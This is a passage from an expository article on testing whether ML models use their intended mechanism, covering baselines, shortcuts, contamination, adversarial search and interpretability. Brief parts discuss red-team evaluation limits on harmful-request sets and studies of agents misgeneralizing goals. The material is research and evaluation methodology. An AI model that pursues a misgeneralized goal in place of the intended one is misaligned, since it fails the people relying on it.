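Researchers may not know how well a model without the intended mechanism would score on a split, however carefully they build it. They can find out by building such a model and testing it. If another model scores no higher, its score is not evidence that it has the mechanism. In the bracket task, for example, a model that receives only the number of opening and closing brackets cannot check nesting, but it could still get a perfect score on Li and colleagues' in-distribution test.

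This control estimates the probability that a model without the mechanism passes, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Researchers can run it by withholding an input the mechanism needs, by using a very simple model, or by planting a shortcut. They can also check whether the test items were in the training data, in which case a model could pass from memory.

### Withholding the necessary input

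A partial-input baseline is a model that sees only part of each example. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers choose which part to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a model from scratch and test it.

The best-known case is SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Given a first sentence (the premise), a model must decide whether a second (the hypothesis) is definitely true, might be true or is definitely false. Doing this properly requires reading the premise. But in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it got 67.0% of the test right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common answer.

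The clues came from the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and had to write one sentence of each kind, and they took shortcuts. To contradict a premise, they often added a word like "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write something that was definitely true, they replaced a word like "dog" with "animal".

Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading models that read both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The researchers concluded that the models relied heavily on the same cues as the classifier. This is plausible, but some items the classifier got right may also be easy for a model that reasons correctly. As *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out, a high score from a partial-input baseline is evidence that the data contain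 a cue, but not that full models rely on it. To find that out, researchers have to change the cue and see whether the model's answer changes.

The same problem affects current models that answer questions about images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four frontier models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. Guessing on multiple-choice questions would account for part of this. Their other experiment is stronger evidence. They trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without any of the X-rays, and on the held-out test it beat the average radiologist and every frontier model they compared it with.

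How researchers run the control affects the result. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they removed the image without comment. Training the blind model can also change the result. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends training a blind model on part of the test set's text, scoring it on the rest, and repeating this with different parts held out. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video, this raised a blind model's score by 17.9 points. On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, it added little, but GPT-4o could already answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the image. A benchmark designer who ran only one of these checks could miss a problem the other would find.

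The control sometimes scores low. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) describes a visual reasoning benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra passed only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts when the images and videos were removed. It passed 67 at least once, mostly by guessing on questions with two possible answers. A model would therefore find it difficult to score high on this benchmark without using the images and videos.

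### Using a much simpler model

Researchers can also give the test to a model that is too simple to have the intended mechanism. TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat popular falsehoods. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the benchmark's original multiple-choice version with the question hidden. In the project *judging by the cover*, a basic statistical model can distinguish true answers from false ones on a two-choice version without seeing the question, using six surface features that include an answer's length and its number of negations.

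*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited a popular fake-news corpus in which all 21,417 real articles came from one news agency, Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones came from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers routinely score above 0.98 on it in F1, a measure with a maximum of 1 that penalizes both missed fakes and false alarms. Verma tested simple models that weighed words and word pairs and had no way to check a claim against the facts, and they did about as well.

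A model that saw only each article's subject label scored 1.000, because real and fake articles never shared a label. Reuters' name appeared in 99% of the real articles, and 19% of the test articles were also in the training set word for word. But when Verma removed all three, F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. The main shortcut was house style. Words like "said" and the names of weekdays pointed to Reuters, while "video" and image credits pointed to the other outlets. Even after Verma deleted the 1,000 most useful words, the score was 0.926.

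Verma then split the corpus by topic, training on Reuters politics articles and fake articles with three of the subject labels, and testing on Reuters world news and fake articles with three other labels. Verma compared the best simple model with DistilBERT, a pretrained transformer with about 66 million parameters. Average precision measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones.

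| | Simple model | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, random split | 0.9995 | 1.0000 |
| Average precision, topic split | 0.9475 | 0.8711 |
| F1, random split | 0.991 | 0.999 |
| F1, topic split, adjusted to the same share of fake articles | 0.943 | 0.689 |

The larger model scored higher than the smaller one on the random split but lower on the topic split, with all five random seeds that Verma tried. DistilBERT's F1 on held-out articles about the training topics was 0.9995, so testing on them didn't reveal the problem. A split by date didn't reveal it either, probably because house style hardly changed over the period.

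Verma's explanation is that no publisher in the corpus has both true and false articles, so a rule based on style and a rule based on truth fit the corpus equally well. Training finds the style rule because it is much easier to learn, and a larger model learns it more precisely.

This seems to explain why DistilBERT did not learn to judge truth, but it doesn't fully explain the collapse. Every real article in the topic test still came from Reuters, so a model that recognized Reuters' style should have kept doing well. By my calculation from Verma's figures, DistilBERT labeled about 77% of the Reuters world-news articles as fake. It probably relied on something narrower, such as Reuters' style in articles about American politics. It also received punctuation and digits, which Verma had removed for the simple model, and these may have given it extra clues about style.

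### Planting a shortcut and then breaking it

In a natural dataset, researchers have to work out afterwards which shortcut a model used. If they plant a shortcut, they can count how often the model follows it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* with small transformers that learned to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. The models wrote out every intermediate step before answering (chain-of-thought reasoning).

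One of their problems asks for the last digit of z⁴ + y, where z is a digit produced by a long calculation. During training, they always chose the digit y so that the answer was z itself. For example, if z is 3, then z⁴ is 81, so y is 2 and the sum is 83, which ends in 3. A model could get this right by doing the arithmetic or by copying z from its earlier steps. At test time, they chose y independently of z. If z is 3 and y is 7, the correct answer is 8, but a model that copies will still answer 3.

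They built six shortcuts like this and tested each on 300 problems with the shortcut intact and 300 with it broken. The last column is calculated from their results, assuming a broken shortcut never gives the right answer.

| Planted shortcut | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, broken | Answers that matched the shortcut | Share of errors that matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the result of a nested calculation | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | over 99% |
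| Copy a hidden intermediate number | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | over 99% |
| Add the first three intermediate results | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 98% |
| Add the last three intermediate results | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 80% |
| Add the positions of the zeros | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 82% |
| Check whether the answer's position is odd or even | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 100% |

In the first five rows the answer is a digit, so random errors would match the shortcut only about one time in nine. The 100% in the last row is less informative because those problems have yes-or-no answers, so every wrong answer must match the shortcut. The 9.7% accuracy in that row is better evidence, since guessing would have scored about 50%.

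Yang and colleagues trained other models of almost the same design to solve each subproblem in a separate context, where the shortcut was not visible. These models scored between 86.0% and 99.7% after the shortcut was broken, so the problems were learnable. The chain-of-thought models could have learned the same procedure, but the shortcut was probably a simpler rule that fit the training data equally well.

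### Looking for test items in the training data

A model can also pass by remembering the answers. SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, draws its 500 problems from public code repositories that many model developers also use for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem whose tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the problem statement didn't specify. GPT-5.2 passed, and its written reasoning included a remark that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software. A skilled programmer who had never seen the fix would probably have failed, so the pass is evidence that GPT-5.2 relied on memory.

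OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. This shows that the models had seen some of the test, but not how much that exposure raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark.

Developers usually look for leaked test items by searching the training data for matching strings of text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, instead searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for items that pose the same problem in different words. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the competition site CodeForces. No standard filtering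 method removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

Deleting the leaked items from a test may not remove their effect on the score. Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, in half and trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of one half. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to 86–88%. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed duplicates into ordinary training data at roughly the rate they had estimated for MBPP. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than models trained without the duplicates.

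How much reworded duplicates raise scores depends on the benchmark. They barely helped on a set of logic puzzles. On MBPP, the improvement carried over to a second programming benchmark, so the model may have learned something useful. The researchers recommend reporting a related benchmark alongside the main one. If only the main score rises, the model has probably learned the benchmark rather than the skill. Scores on their comparison benchmark for MuSR stayed flat, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that benchmark, so the flat result is weak evidence.

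### From a shortcut in the data to a failure at test

A high baseline shows that the data contain a shortcut, but a model might not learn it, or might learn it and still not fail out of distribution. In *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, Hongmin Li (2026) distinguishes learning the shortcut from failing, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

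The task is to predict a label from two signals, the intended signal and a shortcut. The label and both signals are each +1 or −1. Let γ be the correlation between the intended signal and the label, so that the signal is right with probability (1 + γ)/2. Let ρ be the correlation between the shortcut and the label. Only ρ can differ between training and test.

Suppose first that the intended signal is always right (γ = 1) and the shortcut is right 90% of the time in training (ρ = 0.8). Li proves that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights gives the shortcut some weight, but always less than it gives the intended signal. When the two signals disagree, the model therefore follows the intended one, so the shortcut never causes a mistake.

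Now suppose that the intended signal is noisy, with γ = 0.55, so it is right 77.5% of the time. The shortcut is now the better guide in training, and the learner follows it completely. This happens whenever ρ in training is greater than γ. What happens next depends on the test:

| Shortcut's correlation at test | Accuracy of the learned rule | Accuracy of the intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 85% | 77.5% |
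| −0.30 | 35% | 77.5% |

The learned rule is the same in both rows. In the first row, it would score higher than the intended rule on a held-out test from a different distribution. It would score lower only on a test in which ρ falls below γ. Real models have many more signals, and these are rarely independent, so the thresholds won't carry over exactly.

### What a low baseline rules out

When a baseline fails, it is tempting to conclude that the test has no shortcuts. But the failure rules out only the shortcuts that this particular baseline could have used. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this by adding a code word to each sentence of an SNLI pair. The premise gets A, C or E, the hypothesis gets B, D or F, and the combination gives away the answer:

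| | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | definitely true | might be true | definitely false |
| **C** | definitely false | definitely true | might be true |
| **E** | might be true | definitely false | definitely true |

Each code word appears with all three answers, so neither word alone helps predict the answer. If the data contain only these nine combinations, a model given one word of the pair can do no better than chance, but a model given both can get a perfect score by memorizing the table, without understanding any English.

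Real data contain milder versions of this. On the original SNLI, a hypothesis-only version of the language model BERT scored 70.1%, and 74.6% when Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the premise. In one item, the noun "camera" helped the model decide that "The young boy is crying" was false, because children near cameras were usually smiling in similar training examples. With the extra word, the model solved 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model had failed, which researchers would have labeled as hard.

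Building a test to defeat baselines has the same weakness. SWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning, uses wrong answers selected to make a group of simple and partial-input classifiers fail. BERT, a much stronger model that received the full input, then solved the test easily. It may have reasoned better than the classifiers or found shortcuts they had missed, and the classifiers' low scores can't show which. Researchers who report a low baseline should therefore state what input it received, how large it was and how they trained it, so that readers know which shortcuts it could have found.

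## Searching for inputs that expose the wrong rule

Testers can get more direct evidence than baselines provide by looking for an input on which the model makes a mistake that the intended mechanism would not. They can work out such inputs from a specific rival mechanism, edit one feature of an input at a time, change an agent's environment, or search with a program.

### Deriving inputs from a named rival

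The classic example comes from language inference, the task in SNLI of deciding whether a premise makes a hypothesis definitely true. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, named three rules that a model might follow instead of working out what the sentences mean:

| Rule | Answers "definitely true" if the hypothesis | Pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
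| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

They then built a test set, HANS, around these rules. For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for 30,000 in all. They chose words that made every sentence plausible, so that a model couldn't find the answer by rejecting implausible hypotheses.

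McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI, a dataset for the same task with text from several genres. All four did well on MNLI's own test. On HANS they answered "definitely true" almost every time, so they were nearly perfect on examples where the rules work and mostly scored below 10% on examples where the rules fail, compared with 50% for guessing.

The training data contained little evidence against the overlap rule. In MNLI, 2,158 training examples support the rule and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut about negation.

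McCoy and colleagues also retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples built from the HANS templates. Most then did very well on HANS. To check whether the models had just memorized the templates, the researchers left some templates out of the added data and tested on those. BERT handled some of them, but it scored 0% on passive sentences whose hypotheses followed from them. The added data still contained many passive sentences whose hypotheses did not follow, so the retraining may have taught BERT a new wrong rule, that a passive premise never supports its hypothesis.

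### Editing one feature at a time

An item that a model gets wrong usually differs in many ways from those it gets right. If testers change only one feature, they know what caused a change in the answer. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies that the actor paid the judge. If you swap the two nouns in the premise, the implication fails, although the words are the same. The overlap rule gives the same answer both times. (Researchers also use edits like this to grade interpretability tools.)

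Current models are inconsistent enough that one run of each version may mislead. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs solvable problems with flawed versions that a model should reject. It reports that Claude Opus 5 rejected 23 of 30 flawed problems in one run, 26 in another and 29 in a third.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this inconsistency. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

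The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and given several tries they produced at least one correct answer in every family. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average for these five fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between occasional and consistent success ran from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had gotten it wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general.

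A gap like this could come from random slips or from a rule that fails on certain variants, and repeated runs can help distinguish the two. Suppose a model tries each of four variants four times and fails 4 of the 16 attempts. If the failures fall at random, the chance that all four land on the same variant is 4 in 1,820, or about 0.2%. A tester who sees that pattern should check how that variant differs from the others.

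### Moving the goal

A tester can change the environment in which an agent acts. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the video game CoinRun to measure how well agents handle new levels. The agent starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. Although the levels vary widely, the coin is always at the far right, so they can't show whether an agent has learned to get the coin or to go right.

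In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels like these and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally went past the coin to the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels missed it far less often.

The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to "go right", since the coin was always next to a wall in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, had learned a different rule from the same levels. It gave its highest values to positions just before the wall.

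In another experiment, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually went for the gem (89% of 102 cases, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem). The training reward does not determine which choice is right, so designers who test an input like this learn something about the agent but also find that they have not yet specified what they want.

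Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agents went to the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that "go to the corner" was too simple a description of a related network's goal. That network was trained on mazes with the cheese anywhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. They ran it on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner.

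The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the corner, predicted the network's choice correctly 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. Someone who stopped searching at the first maze where the network skipped the cheese would have correctly concluded that it does not always seek cheese, but would have misjudged what it does instead.

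The amount of training variation needed to fix the problem depends on the task. In a replication of CoinRun, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing coins throughout the last 20% of each level during training was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept relying on location until the cheese was placed across quite a large region during training.

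### Forcing a detour

Some wrong rules show up only after several steps. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. It would get a nearly perfect score on a test of single moves.

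The main experiment used routes through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Transformers received an origin and a destination and learned to predict each turn, such as "north" or "southeast". One model trained on shortest paths, another on shortest paths with random changes to street lengths, and a third on random walks. No test pair of origin and destination appeared in training.

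The researchers derived two checks from the definition of a map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different situations, some continuation is possible after only one of them, and the model should allow it only after that route. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

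| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same situation treated alike | Differences respected | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, detour at 1% of turns | Valid routes, detour at 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | about 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 74% |

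The shortest-path model found the true shortest route 97% of the time, so an ordinary held-out test would have made it look excellent. But a few detours put it in situations it could not handle. The random-walk model, which had seen many more kinds of route, did much better.

The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a transformer on the same city to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. This model handled detours better, and the map implied by its routes was more consistent with the real one.

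### Asking a different question

A tester can also keep the inputs the same and ask for a different output. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with a transformer they trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits. Its predictions on held-out sequences were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is the maximum). Both Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law of gravitation can predict such orbits, but Newton's law also gives the force on each planet.

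Vafa and colleagues therefore trained the model further on a small sample of correct forces and tested its predictions of the rest. They reasoned that a model that already used Newtonian mechanics would extrapolate according to Newton's law. When trained on 1% of the forces in our solar system, it predicted the others poorly. They then fitted a formula to its force predictions for each of five samples of simulated solar systems. The five formulas were all different, and none was close to Newton's. One depended only on a single mass and ignored distance.

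A simple comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time, so the examples contained enough information. The transformer failed even when the researchers gave it two correct forces from each test orbit, which left only the change with distance to work out. It also failed when they trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses. These results suggest that the failure wasn't only due to the difficulty of inferring a planet's mass, which barely affects its orbit.

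Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had separate rules of thumb for each task. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) offers a more specific alternative explanation. In a simplified version of the experiment, transformers with access to 100 earlier positions computed the parameters of an ellipse, while those with access to only two computed forces. An ellipse is a correct description of an orbit, so the first kind would predict orbits well without using force. The evidence comes from reading these quantities out of the models' activations, which shows that the information is there but not that the models rely on it. Still, a model without the mechanism a tester expected may have another coherent one.

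### Letting a program search

A program can try far more inputs than a person can. It needs a way to recognize failures, a way to change inputs, and a rule for choosing which changes to keep. In the bracket task, the NESTED rule can check each answer, and swapping neighboring brackets changes their order while keeping the totals equal. The program could start from `))((`, which a first-bracket model correctly rejects. One swap gives `)()(`, which the model also correctly rejects. A second swap gives `())(`, which it wrongly accepts.

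Developers also use one language model to search for misbehavior in another, as in automated alignment audits. The searching model can write realistic situations that no simple edit would produce, but someone still has to check whether the failures it reports are real.

The taxi study included a basic guided search, in which Vafa and colleagues made each detour the legal turn that the model ranked lowest instead of a random one. With detours at 75% of turns, this cut the random-walk model's valid routes from 74% to 51%. But with detours at 1% of turns, the noisy-shortest-path model produced more valid routes with guided detours (64%) than with random ones (52%). That difference could be chance, but a search meant to be adversarial isn't always harder than a random test.

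### What a clean random test still allows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs. The probability that it passes n independent random trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the highest failure rate that remains reasonably plausible is 0.3%. At that rate, the model would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. It might also never fail, since that limit is not an estimate of the true rate.

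*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to eight public sets of harmful requests. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000, it has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. Reducing that chance below 5% takes more than 2,995 requests, but the largest of the eight sets has 2,100.

The bound holds only for the distribution the trials came from. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports no failures in 604 cases of translating English into a formal engineering language, which gives a bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate. The paper limits that claim to the mixture of cases it tested.

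Suppose a model follows a rival rule that fails on one test input in 10,000. It has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 trials, and the 0.3% bound on its failure rate is correct for inputs like those in the test. But if the rival and intended rules disagree on 5% of deployment inputs, the model's failure rate in deployment will be 5%, more than 16 times the bound.

The trials also have to be independent. A thousand runs of one prompt give evidence mainly about that prompt. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at how AI developers report results at or near zero. An OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks, with the model given 30 tries at each. Neither count can be used directly as n in the formula. A reported "0%" gives no bound without the number of trials, and it may be rounded.

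Random sampling can also help estimate how many kinds of failure are still unseen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once to bound the chance that the next session contains a new kind. If many kinds have appeared only once, others are probably still missing from the sample. This bound also applies only if later sessions resemble the ones sampled.

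### When an adversarial search finds nothing

An adversarial search chooses inputs that seem likely to cause a failure, often using earlier results to choose later ones, so its attempts are not a random sample of deployment inputs. If a search finds failures on 10% of its attempts, the failure rate in ordinary use may be far lower. If it makes 50,000 attempts and finds nothing, we can't use 3/50,000 as an upper bound on the deployment failure rate, because the search may have tried only inputs that don't trigger the failure.

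Testing every possible input would find any that expose the wrong rule, but this is rarely possible. The number of bracket strings grows from 16 at length four to about 1.1 trillion at length 40.

A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence for the intended mechanism if it would usually have exposed a model with the wrong rule. Testers can estimate how often it would by running the same search on models in which they have planted a wrong rule. If the search exposes nine out of ten of these models, finding nothing in the model under test multiplies the odds in favor of the intended mechanism by about 10, assuming the search reports no false failures on a model that has that mechanism. This factor applies only to wrong rules that are about as easy to find as the planted ones, and a rule that nobody thought to plant may be much harder to find.

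### When a failure does not show a missing mechanism

A confirmed failure shows that the model doesn't always give the intended answer on inputs of that kind, but the model may still have the intended mechanism. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the internal rules and states that explain an ability, from performance, the behavior on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) compares a student who passes a test by cheating with one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. It argues that researchers almost always use the distinction to discount language models' successes and rarely to discount their failures.

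*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses models that miscount the letters in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. The mistake is then closer to poor eyesight than to an inability to count. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with answer formats. A model may fail to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the correct answer than to the wrong one.

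Testers can check explanations like these by removing the extra difficulty while still requiring the mechanism. For example, they could write "strawberry" with spaces between the letters, or compare the probabilities of two answers instead of asking for one in a fixed format. If the model still fails, the extra difficulty is less likely to be the cause.

The direction of the errors also helps distinguish a wrong rule from a test that is too hard. If HANS were just too hard, models should have made mistakes both when the hypothesis followed and when it didn't. Crowd workers who completed part of it averaged only 76%, but their accuracy was similar in the two cases, at 75% when the hypothesis followed and 77% when it didn't. Nearly all the models' errors were judgments that the hypothesis followed when it didn't, as the three rules predict. Similarly, an agent that gets past every obstacle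 in CoinRun and then skips the coin has not failed for lack of skill.

A model can have some of the right knowledge and not use it. Earlier work found that BERT matches verbs to their subjects well, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet it scored 0% on HANS sentence pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", so whatever grammar it knew, it did not use it to judge these pairs. McCoy and colleagues think that training on MNLI did not make clear how this knowledge applies to inference.

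The taxi models are a harder case. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes and found impossible streets, including some that would have to pass over others. To test whether occasional slips could explain this, they added random errors to perfect routes at the model's own error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model's map was incoherent. But *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found a highly faithful map of Manhattan inside the random-walk model, and interventions showed that the model used it to navigate. The earlier check had ruled out random slips, but not systematic faults in how the model finds its place on the map or chooses a route through it. The detour results were correct and the model was unreliable, but its routes alone could not show which part of the process had failed.

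## Intervening inside a model to test a claimed mechanism

Some rival mechanisms give the same output on every input, such as checking brackets by tracking depth or by deleting pairs. In other cases, such as the taxi-route transformers, the model gives wrong outputs that don't show which part of the process failed. In both cases, researchers can learn more by changing something inside the model while it runs and seeing how the output responds.

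### Three interventions on one small sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The version below fills in the details for a transformer.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each word or symbol it reads, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, several attention heads first copy information from other positions in the text, each with its own learned pattern of where to copy from. Then a small network called an MLP does a further calculation on each vector separately.

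Suppose a two-layer transformer reads `1 2 3 =` and outputs 6, and that it does all the work in the vector for the equals sign:

1. In layer 1, head A copies in the first number and head B copies in the second. The MLP adds them, which leaves a partial sum of 3.
2. In layer 2, head C copies in the third number, and the MLP adds it to the partial sum.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. If a researcher sets head A's output to zero, the answer becomes 0 + 2 + 3 = 5. (Researchers often substitute the head's average output instead, because zero may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive.) The wrong answer shows that the network needs head A. But any network that adds correctly has to get the first number from somewhere, so we learn little about how it does the sum.

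Activation patching replaces a component's activation on the input under test (the base) with its activation on a different input (the donor). Here the donor could be `4 2 3 =`, for which the network outputs 9. Copying head A's output from the donor run into the base run changes the answer from 6 to 9, while copying head B's output changes nothing. This shows that head A carries the first number.

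An interchange intervention is a patch whose effect the researcher predicts from a hypothesized algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm, specifies which activation holds each variable, and works out what the algorithm would output if one variable took its value from the donor. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y and stores it in the equals sign's vector after layer 1. If the researcher copies that vector from a donor (x′, y′, z′), the output should be x′ + y′ + z. With the base 1, 2, 3 and the donor 4, 5, 6, that is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

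Those are the numbers that Geiger and colleagues use, and on their own they cannot show which two numbers the network adds first. A donor of 4, 5, 9 works better:

| Numbers added in layer 1 | Output with donor 4, 5, 6 | Output with donor 4, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Second and third | 11 + 1 = 12 | 14 + 1 = 15 |
| First and third | 10 + 2 = 12 | 13 + 2 = 15 |

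A swap, like a test input, separates two mechanisms only if they would produce different outputs for it. Geiger and colleagues require the algorithm and the network to agree for every pair of inputs, which would include the pairs that separate the mechanisms. The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network, a simplified but accurate description of what causes what inside it.

In practice, the network and the algorithm usually agree on only some swaps. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps for which the two give the same output. Real networks tend to spread a variable over many components, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the definition to cover this.

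A simpler method is to train a small model, called a probe, to predict a variable from the activations. But Geiger and colleagues built a network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. In the example above, the third number might be present in the equals sign's vector after layer 1 without any later component using it. A probe would find it, but changing it with a swap would not affect the output.

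Geiger and colleagues also tried interchange interventions on a difficult language-inference test, on which a BERT model scored 88.5% and an older type of network scored 46.3%. The BERT model partly followed the structure of the algorithm that generated the correct answers, while the older network did not follow it at all.

### Clock and pizza

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do modular addition with the numbers 0 to 58. They concluded that networks with the same perfect accuracy had learned different algorithms.

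In the two main kinds of network, each number is a point on a circle. On a 12-hour dial the points are 30° apart, and the two algorithms would add 3 and 4 as follows:

- The clock algorithm adds the angles: 90° + 120° = 210°, which is 7 o'clock. To do this, the network has to multiply parts of the two vectors together, which attention makes possible.
- The pizza algorithm averages the two points. Their midpoint lies in the direction 105°, which is half of 210°. The midpoint of 2 and 5 lies in the same direction. The midpoint of 8 and 11, which also add up to 7, lies in exactly the opposite direction. All pairs that add up to 7 therefore have midpoints on one line through the center, and the network only has to work out which line a midpoint is on. This takes absolute values but no multiplication.

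The pizza algorithm has a weakness. On the dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. With 59 numbers no two points are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The weakness shows up in the score that each algorithm gives to a candidate answer c:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

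Here w is 2πk/59, where k is a whole number that sets how the numbers are spaced around the circle. Both scores are highest when c is the correct answer, but the pizza score shrinks toward zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different spacings, so a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

Zhong and colleagues compared a typical network of each kind:

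| Measurement | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
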